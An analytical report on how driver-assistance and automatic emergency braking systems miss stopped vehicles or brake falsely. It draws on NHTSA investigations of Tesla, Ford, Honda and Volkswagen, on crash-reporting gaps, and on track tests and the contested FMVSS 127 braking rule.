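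In December 2026, Ford announced a second generation of BlueCruise, which it developed in-house and will introduce on its Fathom electric pickup. Levin writes in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the system will handle highway interchanges and merges under driver supervision. The driver will therefore still be responsible for noticing a stopped vehicle.

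## What complaints, defect investigations and crash statistics show

A single crash can show how a system failed, but not how often such failures happen. In the United States, much of the public evidence on their frequency comes from NHTSA, which collects complaints from car owners and crash reports from manufacturers. If the agency suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to a more thorough engineering analysis. The manufacturer may then recall the cars, or the agency may close the case without a recall.

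Missed detections mostly appear in these records as crashes, while false alarms mostly appear as complaints from drivers whose cars braked unnecessarily.

### Tesla crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla crashes at emergency scenes in August 2021. When the agency upgraded the investigation in June 2022, it covered 16 crashes, which had injured at least 15 people and killed one.

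Where video was available, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact, or 250 m at 70 mph. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although every car had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of the eleven cars gave no attention alert before the final minute, and four of those nine gave none at all. The drivers had satisfied Autopilot's attention check without noticing a fire truck or police car in front of them.

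NHTSA's later, much larger review, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. These crashes caused 14 deaths and at least 49 injuries. In the other 256, the car left the road, either on a slippery surface or after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

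The figure of 211 includes a truck turning across a highway in Virginia and a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina, so it is not a count of stopped vehicles. NHTSA does not say how many of the vehicles were stationary.

For 109 of the frontal crashes in the review, NHTSA was able to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
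|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Even from 70 mph, automatic emergency braking (AEB) can stop the car if it starts about 1.6 seconds before impact. In 101 of the 109 crashes, AEB would have had time to prevent the collision if it had recognized the hazard as soon as a person could. Recognizing hazards that early is difficult. At 70 mph, a hazard ten seconds away is more than 300 m off and covers only a few pixels in a wide-view camera's image, and a crossing truck may be visible long before it is in the way. But few of these crashes involved hazards that appeared too late for any system to react.

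NHTSA found the same pattern across all Tesla models and hardware versions, including cars with radar and cars with cameras alone. Neither design eliminated frontal crashes, but NHTSA gives no crash rates for comparing the two designs.

### A recall to improve driver attention

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the system took over much of the driving but had only weak measures to keep the driver attentive. Tesla issued a software update meant to make the warnings more effective and help drivers tell which functions were on.

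The recall was not intended to improve the cars' detection of stopped vehicles. NHTSA could establish a defect without explaining why the radar or camera had missed them, because drivers were supposed to compensate for such misses and Autopilot did too little to ensure that they could. The largest investigation of these crashes therefore provides a lot of evidence about driver attention but little about detection.

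Almost all of the cars, 2,007,492 of them, had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear whether the update works. NHTSA opened a query into the recall in April 2024, on the day it closed the Autopilot investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested updated cars with the cabin camera obscured, it could not identify any difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

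The count of 20 crashes in about four months is not evidence of an improvement, because it is not comparable with NHTSA's earlier figure. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds in roughly a year up to August 2023, or about 70 every four months. But crash reports can take months to arrive, and not every car received the update immediately. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by December 2026.

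NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) deals more directly with what the cars can detect. The investigation covers about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's more capable system, which a driver must still supervise. NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to recognize when poor visibility has impaired it, and so does not warn the driver properly. The preliminary evaluation ended in March 2026.

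### Near misses in Fords

The Ford investigation deals directly with stationary vehicles. NHTSA opened it in April 2024 after the fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and upgraded it in January 2025. It focuses on 129,222 Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise, but Ford also had to provide data on its other partially automated models, for a total of about 2.5 million vehicles. Most of those have a system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

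Across all these vehicles, NHTSA found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash. In six of the crashes, including the two fatal ones, the front of a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. In the reports without a crash, drivers repeatedly said that adaptive cruise control (ACC) had failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow vehicle ahead. They often added that they had not expected this, and that they had avoided a collision only by braking hard or because the car's collision avoidance system intervened.

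These near misses are valuable evidence because most missed detections leave no record if the driver brakes in time. They also help distinguish what ACC did from what the collision avoidance system did. If the collision avoidance system braked, the sensors must have detected the vehicle by then. ACC may not have responded to it because of Ford's speed cut-off, or the system may have recognized the vehicle only when it was too close for gentle braking.

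NHTSA does not say how many of the 2,004 reports describe this problem, so the total cannot be used as a count of missed vehicles. It also does not say how many of these incidents happened above the cut-off speed. However, it concluded that the limits on detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors" in the crashes and in several similar near misses.

The upgrade lets NHTSA test the vehicles and study whether drivers can respond when the system reaches its limits. No recall or closing report appears to have followed by December 2026.

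### Phantom braking in Teslas

Tesla drivers reported false braking far more often than NHTSA recorded frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The agency opened the case in February 2022 with 314 complaints and eventually received 1,182. Reports made to Tesla brought the total to about 25,900.

Typically, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. A 15 mph drop in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², close to the ISO limit for ACC at higher speeds. NHTSA likewise attributed the braking to cruise control and Tesla's steering systems, and treated it separately from AEB. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

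Many drivers reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road, so the camera software may have mistaken shadows for obstacles. NHTSA found that some of the behavior in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. That timing makes it more likely that removing radar contributed to the behavior, but NHTSA did not publish a comparison with similar cars that still used radar.

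On June 29, 2026, NHTSA closed the case without requiring any action from Tesla. It had found no crashes and considered the danger low, because the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough for the vehicle behind to hit them. Reports had also become rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 that addressed the problem and may explain much of the decline. However, complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, including news of the investigation. Some owners may have stopped reporting the problem because they had grown used to it or no longer used cruise control.

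Together with the Autopilot crashes, these figures suggest that false alarms in Teslas have been common and mostly harmless, while missed detections have been rarer and sometimes fatal. Because a missed detection can do more harm than a false alarm, one would expect this pattern even with a well-chosen threshold, so it does not show that Tesla chose the wrong one. The crashes also depended on the driver failing to respond.

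### False emergency braking in other vehicles

False braking by AEB has done more harm. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating reports that Honda CR-Vs and Accords braked with nothing in their way (*Honda Preliminary Evaluation PE22003*). It upgraded the investigation in April 2024 and added newer models, bringing the total to about 3 million cars. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) counts 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Including Honda's reports raises the totals to 47 alleged crashes and 93 incidents with injuries, so at least 46 of the injury incidents involved no crash.

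Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or had told them the braking was normal. Misunderstanding probably explains some complaints, because a driver may not notice the vehicle the car braked for. But in July 2026, American Honda told dealers in its *Product Update* (2026) that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration, and instructed them to install new software.

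The update covers most 2017–2019 CR-Vs and the 2018–2020 Accords, while NHTSA's investigation extends to 2022 models of both. Honda calls it a product update, not a safety recall. The bulletin does not mention the investigation or say whether the new software raises the threshold for braking.

A second Honda investigation concerns the Insight and Passport. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports from owners and Honda, including three alleged crashes. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025, on the same day as the Ford investigation.

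NHTSA also investigated the Volkswagen Atlas for the same alleged defect. Its preliminary evaluation covered 156,376 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). *Volkswagen Preliminary Evaluation PE23017* gives a total of 264 reports, including two that involved a crash and eight that alleged an injury. NHTSA continued with only the 2019 model because false braking in the 2018 model was about as common as in comparable Volkswagens. That comparison does not show that the 2018 model's rate was acceptable.

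The table compares the four investigations of cars. The complaints are only those that owners sent to NHTSA, while the crashes also include those that manufacturers reported.

| Cars | Vehicles covered | Complaints to NHTSA | Complaints per 1,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 1,182 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 1,294 | 0.4 | 47 |
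| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 106 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 156,376 | 69 | 0.4 | 2 |

Tesla owners complained about four times as often per car, but none of their complaints alleged a crash. If they had alleged crashes as often as complaints about the CR-V and Accord did, there would have been about 28 such complaints. The most likely reason is that the Teslas slowed at a rate typical of cruise control, whereas the Hondas and Volkswagens applied their emergency brakes. This supports the argument that gentle braking makes false alarms less dangerous, although NHTSA had not necessarily confirmed the alleged crashes.

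Heavy trucks have the same problem. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks that may misidentify an object and stop unexpectedly. NHTSA upgraded that case in October 2025.

Some cases of false automatic emergency braking have led to recalls. In October 2021, Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars because a software update could trigger false collision warnings or emergency braking. Tesla could trace that problem to a particular update. It is harder to decide whether a system that occasionally mistakes a bridge for a car is defective, because it may be working as its engineers designed it.

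### How often bridges are to blame

People who file complaints seldom identify what the car braked for. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a small sample of ten false AEB activations with identified triggers, two of which were overhead structures. The sample comes from drives recorded by comma.ai, a company that sells an add-on driver-assistance device, and includes only cases in which the driver did not intervene.

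With only ten cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. The rate of false braking can't be calculated from this sample without the distance the cars had driven. The sample does confirm that overhead structures trigger AEB in real traffic. Scholtes and Eckstein also cite a survey in which Tesla owners reported phantom braking at such structures.

The share may understate the problem engineers face. Production systems already include measures to avoid braking for bridges, and the two events happened despite them. Without those measures, bridges might cause many more false alarms. A manufacturer could find out by running an unfiltered version of the software in the background on customers' cars and recording how often it would have braked. None of the companies in these investigations has published such figures.

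### Why complaints do not give an error rate

Complaints alone can't show how often a system brakes falsely, because they include neither the total number of errors nor the distance driven with the system on. If the 695,000 Teslas in the phantom-braking case each covered 20,000 km a year for four years, the 25,900 reports would amount to one for every 2.1 million km.

The real rate must be higher, because most drivers do not report every incident. If they reported one in 100, the cars would have braked falsely about once every 21,000 km. If cruise control was also on for only a fifth of the distance, the rate would be once every 4,300 km of use. The same reports are compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 500, and a manufacturer's engineers would consider the lowest rate excellent and the highest a serious problem.

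Missed detections are even harder to count. Drivers notice at once when a car brakes for nothing, but an attentive driver approaching a stopped vehicle will brake and may never find out whether the car would have responded. Drivers who do notice a failure may blame themselves for expecting too much. The 2,004 Ford reports therefore probably represent a small fraction of the times ACC failed to slow for a stopped vehicle.

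A system can miss a stopped vehicle only when the car encounters one, so the relevant rate is the share of stopped vehicles it misses. Nobody outside the companies knows how many stopped vehicles their cars encounter. Manufacturers with connected cars could estimate this rate and the false-alarm rate from their own data, but neither is public for any of the systems NHTSA has investigated.

### How manufacturers learn of crashes

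Crashes are easier to count than near misses, but crash records are still incomplete. Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial automation. Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about, and how they learn of them varies widely.

Tesla receives crash data from its cars over the cellular network if there is a signal and the antenna survives the crash. According to NHTSA, the data come largely from crashes that set off an airbag or another device with a small explosive charge, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. The agency also found crashes with Autopilot on for which the cars had sent Tesla no data.

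Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes. NTSB investigators found that Ford's connected-car data contained no direct sign of a crash, such as a record of an airbag deploying. They also found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where the information came from, and concluded that NHTSA's crash data were probably incomplete. A company that collects more data can therefore appear to have more dangerous cars. For this reason, NHTSA did not simply compare Tesla's crash count with other companies', though it did not think better data collection fully explained the difference.

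Because of these gaps, crashes caused by false alarms may be underreported more than those caused by missed detections. A car that hits a stopped vehicle at highway speed will usually set off its airbags, so Tesla is likely to learn of the crash. A car that brakes falsely and gets hit from behind is less likely to set them off. The reporting order covers partial automation, so it does not apply if a person is driving and AEB brakes by mistake.

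Some crashes are also missing from owner complaints. The Ford investigation lists four crashes in which Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles, killing three people in total. No owner had complained to NHTSA about any of the four, and the agency had reports of them only because of the standing order.

Reports can also arrive late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had identified numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. It opened an audit to find out whether the company was complying with the order. Until such reports arrive, a recent software version can look safer than it is.

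### Rear-end crashes with and without AEB

Studies that compare similar cars with and without AEB avoid some of these problems, because they do not depend on anyone noticing what the system did. One of the largest comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which manufacturers share data with NHTSA. In results published in January 2025, AEB reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023.

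AEB therefore prevents far more collisions than its well-known failures might suggest, and it seems to have improved somewhat. But rear-end crashes happen in many situations, including in slow traffic and when the car ahead brakes. A system could prevent half of them and still miss most disabled cars on dark highways, because crashes into such cars are a small share of the total. The reduction also does not show how often cars with AEB braked unnecessarily and were hit from behind.

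The evidence for partial automation is weaker. In 2024, IIHS reported little sign that it prevented crashes beyond those that AEB and other crash-avoidance features already prevent. This may be because AEB works whether or not partial automation is on, so switching on cruise control and lane centering adds no emergency braking. If the cruise control is designed to ignore stopped vehicles at highway speed, it provides no protection against hitting one.

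## Track tests and the US braking rule

Track tests, unlike complaints and crash records, show how many stopped vehicles a car approached as well as how many it hit. But engineers choose the speed, the light and the target, so a car that passes under those conditions may still fail on a dark highway.

### How a stopped-vehicle test works

Testers put a dummy car in the lane, bring the test car up to a set speed and drive it at the dummy's rear without braking. Instruments record when the warning comes on, when the car starts to brake and its speed if it hits the dummy. The dummy is soft, so a car can hit it without serious damage. It also has to resemble a real car to the sensors, so the US braking rule specifies its dimensions, its appearance in visible and near-infrared light, and how strongly it reflects radar.

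The dummy stands still throughout the test, so the radar never detects it moving, which is the hardest case for radar. The test is easy in other ways. The eCFR text defines the lead vehicle as a test device in the same lane as the test car and facing the same way, so the camera views a car's rear straight on. The fire truck parked diagonally at Culver City would not fit that definition. A typical track also has no guardrail posts or signs next to the dummy to mask its radar echo.

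Testers repeat each approach because a system may stop the car once and fail the next time. A handful of runs is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that fails one run in five would still pass five in a row about a third of the time.

The table shows the highest speed at which each program tests automatic emergency braking (AEB) against a stopped car, and the distance a car needs to stop from that speed at an average deceleration of 0.9 g.

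| Test | Top speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier NHTSA and IIHS tests | 25 mph | 7 m |
| Newer IIHS test | 43 mph | 21 m |
| Euro NCAP | 50 mph (80 km/h) | 28 m |
| US braking rule | 62 mph | 44 m |

The US rule requires a car to recognize the dummy from about six times as far away as the early tests did. Both Fords in the 2024 crashes were going more than 70 mph, faster than any of these tests.

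The slowest tests set the standard for most AEB systems now on American roads. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit AEB to at least 95 percent of their light vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the last target, which added heavy pickups and vans. AEB counted toward the pledge if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car could therefore qualify even if it hit a stopped vehicle at 20 mph in the 25 mph test.

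Many current systems do much better than that. In 2024, IIHS replaced its original test with the faster one, which also uses a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. The trailer is useful because a system that recognizes the rear of a car may not recognize the rear of a truck.

### Cut-out tests

In a standard test, the dummy is in view during the whole approach, whereas in a cut-out test a lead vehicle hides it until late. Euro NCAP added a cut-out scenario to its protocols after poor results in its 2018 trials with stationary vehicles.

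The difficulty of such a test depends largely on how late the lead vehicle moves aside. At 50 mph, a car that brakes at 0.9 g must start braking about 1.3 seconds before it would hit the dummy. If the dummy comes into view three seconds before impact, the system has 1.7 seconds to detect it, classify it and work out that it is in the lane, compared with only 0.7 seconds if the dummy appears two seconds before impact.

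Adaptive cruise control (ACC) could not stop the car in either case. Braking at 3.5 m/s², it would have to start 3.2 seconds before impact. It could still slow the car, leaving less speed for automatic emergency braking (AEB) to remove, but a manufacturer that wants its cars to avoid the dummy has to rely on AEB.

The US rule has no cut-out test. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment supplier 4activeSystems, lists three scenarios with a vehicle ahead, which is either stopped, moving slowly or braking.

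### How cars have performed

Results at moderate speeds have improved quickly. In an early set of IIHS tests, three of six cars avoided the dummy in every run, at speeds up to 43 mph. The share of vehicles that avoided it at 43 mph then rose sharply between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

NHTSA tested cars in 2023 to find out whether they could meet the rule it was writing. One car avoided contact in every test except three of the five in which the vehicle ahead braked, and in those three it hit the dummy vehicle at about 3 mph or less (NHTSA, 2024). The agency adds that the car cost less than the market average, so good performance did not depend on expensive equipment.

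The time available to react may explain why this car coped better with a stopped vehicle than with one it had tracked in motion. One of the braking tests put the cars 12 m apart at 50 mph, a gap that the following car covers in about half a second, so the outcome depends mostly on how fast the system reacts and how hard the car can brake. A stationary dummy on an empty track is in view for much longer, which gives the system time to collect more sensor data.

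The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, objected that one car passing some of the time does not show that the whole fleet can comply. NHTSA replied that the law lets it set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, even if no existing car meets every requirement. NHTSA's test results show that at least one production car traveling at 62 mph could stop before hitting a stationary dummy, but they are too few to show how reliably it would do so.

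In November 2026, NHTSA announced that, in preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates. These results are compatible with the rapid improvement that IIHS found, because a car needs twice as much distance to stop from 62 mph as from 43 mph.

### What the US rule requires

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in May 2024. It covers cars, SUVs, pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds. In track tests, these vehicles must avoid touching a stopped dummy car at speeds of up to 62 mph. The standard also requires automatic emergency braking to work at any speed between 6 and 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent.

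Between 62 and 90 mph, the requirement is much weaker than it sounds. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to define "operate" and "imminent", but the agency declined. It also says the rule does not dictate when the brakes must come on or how hard. A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 75 mph has to slow down, but the rule does not specify by how much.

This gap covers many fatal crashes. In the rule, reproduced in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), NHTSA reports that 60 percent of fatal rear-end crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 60 mph or less. The other 40 percent presumably happened mostly on faster roads, where drivers often exceed 62 mph.

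Darkness is a similar problem. Only about half of fatal rear-end crashes happened in daylight, but the rule's tests in the dark use pedestrian dummies. A car could therefore comply without ever having stopped for an unlit car in a night test. The NTSB says the standard addresses the two Ford crashes, which both happened at night. That is true of the general duty to brake but not of the track tests.

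The rule does not require ACC to respond to stopped vehicles either. Ford could keep its speed cut-off for stationary vehicles if AEB met the standard. At 70 mph, drivers would still depend on AEB or their own attention.

The rule would have changed the Fords directly, because it prohibits a control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, though the system may deactivate itself in certain situations. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to allow such a switch, and the agency refused. The car must also warn the driver if it detects a fault or a blocked sensor that prevents AEB from meeting the standard.

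NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. These figures include pedestrians, so they don't measure how many crashes into stopped vehicles the rule would prevent.

### Braking from 146 feet away

The NTSB gives the example of a car that brakes at 1 g from 146 feet away. The car stops in time from 62 mph, but from 74 mph it hits the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. A system that passes the 62 mph test might therefore help at higher speeds by slowing the car before impact.

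The impact speed is √(*v*² − 2*ad*), where *v* is the speed when braking starts, *a* is the deceleration and *d* is the distance. At a constant 1 g, a car would need only 129 feet to stop from 62 mph. An average of 0.9 g fits both of the NTSB's results better, and brakes that take a moment to reach 1 g could produce that average. The table uses 0.9 g to extend the example to the top of the rule's speed range.

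| Speed when braking starts | Distance needed to stop | Impact speed after braking from 146 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 62 mph | 143 feet | No impact |
| 74 mph | 203 feet | 39 mph |
| 80 mph | 238 feet | 50 mph |
| 90 mph | 301 feet | 65 mph |

An extra 12 mph at the start leads to an impact at 39 mph because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of a stop. The faster car needs about 60 feet to slow from 74 to 62 mph. It then has 86 feet left, but stopping from 62 mph takes 143 feet.

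The distance at which a real system starts braking might depend on speed. At 62 mph, 146 feet corresponds to a time to collision (TTC) of 1.6 seconds. If the system also started braking at 1.6 seconds at 74 mph, it would brake from 174 feet away and hit the vehicle at about 28 mph. But it would have to recognize the vehicle from farther away. In Philadelphia, the stopped car did not appear in the Ford's log until it was about 50 feet away.

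### Would the rule cause more false braking?

Manufacturers argue that cars would have to brake earlier, on weaker evidence, to pass, and NHTSA's measurements give this some support. In tests of three vehicles at 10 to 25 mph, the time to collision at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds.

If the timing varied as much at 62 mph, a car that started braking 0.15 seconds too late to stop would hit the dummy at about 19 mph. To pass every run, its manufacturer would have to make the system usually brake earlier, when it has less evidence to base the decision on. NHTSA responds that manufacturers control how much their cars vary. That is largely true, but until they reduce the variation, they need the earlier braking point.

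The petitioners asked NHTSA to let a car pass if it succeeded in most of its runs, such as five out of seven. The agency refused with good reason, because a car that hits the dummy in one run out of five would pass a five-out-of-seven test about 85 percent of the time. But NHTSA set no limit on the number of runs. A car that fails only 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 runs, so manufacturers have to aim for near-perfect performance.

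Volkswagen and Toyota asked for a different concession, that the rule allow contact at up to 10 km/h (6 mph). This would hardly reduce false braking, though they presented it partly as a way to do so. A car approaching at 100 km/h (62 mph) could travel less than half a meter farther before it had to brake. It would cover that distance in less than 0.02 seconds, far too little time for the sensors to gather better evidence.

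The concession would also have left people in the cars at some risk of injury. NHTSA estimates that when two cars collide with a 10 mph difference in speed, the risk of minor injury is 21.9 percent and the risk of death is 0.1 percent. The agency acknowledges that data on low-speed crashes between cars are too limited for precise estimates.

There is a broader disagreement about who should be responsible for false braking once the rule applies. The Alliance compared false braking to the injuries caused by the fixed force of early air bags, which NHTSA addressed by changing the air bag standard. It said that recalling cars for false braking would be unfair if manufacturers had made them more sensitive to comply with the braking rule.

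NHTSA rejected the comparison. It said early air bags had to deploy with great force to meet the standard, whereas the braking rule doesn't require a car to brake for an obstacle that isn't there. The agency instead compared false braking to air bag inflators that rupture because of poor engineering.

The Alliance's comparison has more merit than NHTSA acknowledges, because a manufacturer that cannot improve its sensors or software enough has to lower the confidence threshold to pass. The results of the car that did well in NHTSA's 2023 tests suggest that some manufacturers have a better option, but NHTSA did not report how often that car braked falsely on ordinary roads.

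NHTSA also argues that investigations and recalls suit false braking better than a fixed standard because the circumstances vary so much, and it calls this approach effective and workable. But investigations can be slow. The agency took more than four years to close its phantom-braking case against Tesla, and two years to upgrade its investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord. In the meantime, drivers would have to put up with any false braking, with no switch to turn AEB off.

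### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

NHTSA made small changes to the rule in November 2024 but kept its main requirements. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive. On January 17, 2025, the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the rule.

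The court has not had to decide whether the rule would cause false braking. Three days after the Alliance filed its petition, the incoming Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA (2025) moved the start date of the November changes to March 20 but kept the same deadline for new cars. In February, the government asked the court to put the case on hold, and the Alliance did not object. Harris and colleagues report that the case was still on hold in April 2026.

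On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to give most manufacturers until September 2031 to comply, two years longer than the current rule allows. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA also proposed to clarify how much test speeds may vary and to add a procedure for checking that cars detect faults in their AEB.

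This is a marked change from 2024, when the agency cited rapid progress as evidence that manufacturers could meet the original deadline. Its new test results might justify the change, but the agency would need to show how many cars failed, at what speeds and by how much. Those details matter because a car that touches the dummy at 3 mph may need only a software adjustment, while one that never recognizes the dummy in low light may need different sensors, which take longer to develop and install.

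The National Consumers League (2026) and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance that includes consumer groups and insurers, objected to the delay the same day. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, the alliance's president, Chase (2026), pointed out that the original schedule had already given manufacturers more than five years and that about 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB.

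The second point is weak, because a system that meets only the voluntary pledge may be far from meeting the rule. Chase also questions why the government is delaying AEB while speeding up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which also brake automatically. But many autonomous vehicles carry more sensors than an ordinary car, so their performance does not show what a cheaper system can do.

A stronger objection is the possible loss of life. If two model years went without the required improvements, NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year implies roughly 720 more deaths over the years those cars stay on the road. The actual number would probably be lower because manufacturers are improving AEB anyway, and IIHS's test gives them a reason to continue.

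The September 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. The agency is accepting comments, including data on false braking, for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

### Two tests for a rare error

The rule already includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which road crews use to cover unsafe pavement. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path. In both, AEB must not add 0.25 g or more of braking. The limit is fairly generous, since a car could lose 10 mph over two seconds without reaching it.

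The tests address two known problems, radar echoes from metal on the road and errors in predicting the car's path. NHTSA says it chose what it believes are the most common situations of this kind, but acknowledges they are "certainly not comprehensive". Neither test includes a bridge or an overhead sign, the structures Ford cited as its reason for ignoring stationary vehicles at high speed.

If the software mistakes every steel plate for a car, one track run will reveal the error. But many false alarms are less predictable and may require an unusual combination of light, road shape and reflections, which a few runs are unlikely to reproduce.

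The hypothetical detector that braked for one harmless object in 1,000, or about 100 times in 100,000 km, would have a 98 percent chance of passing 20 test runs in a row. Showing that a system brakes for fewer than one harmless object in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a false alarm, and the result would apply only to the objects in the test.

The tests apply only to AEB, so they don't cover false braking by cruise control, as in the Tesla phantom-braking case. A car could pass both tests and still slow down for shadows on the highway when cruise control is on.

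Before adopting the tests, NHTSA considered having manufacturers document how they design their systems to prevent false braking, or having cars store data about it. Stored data would be better suited to measuring a rare error, because a million cars each driving 20,000 km a year cover 20 billion km annually. Someone would still have to determine which activations were false, since a driver who steers around a real obstacle at the last moment may leave a record similar to that of a false activation.

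Manufacturers are best placed to provide such data, and they have a reason to if they believe the rule will increase false braking. The most useful evidence would come from running two versions of the same system in the background on ordinary roads, one tuned to pass the 62 mph test and one not.
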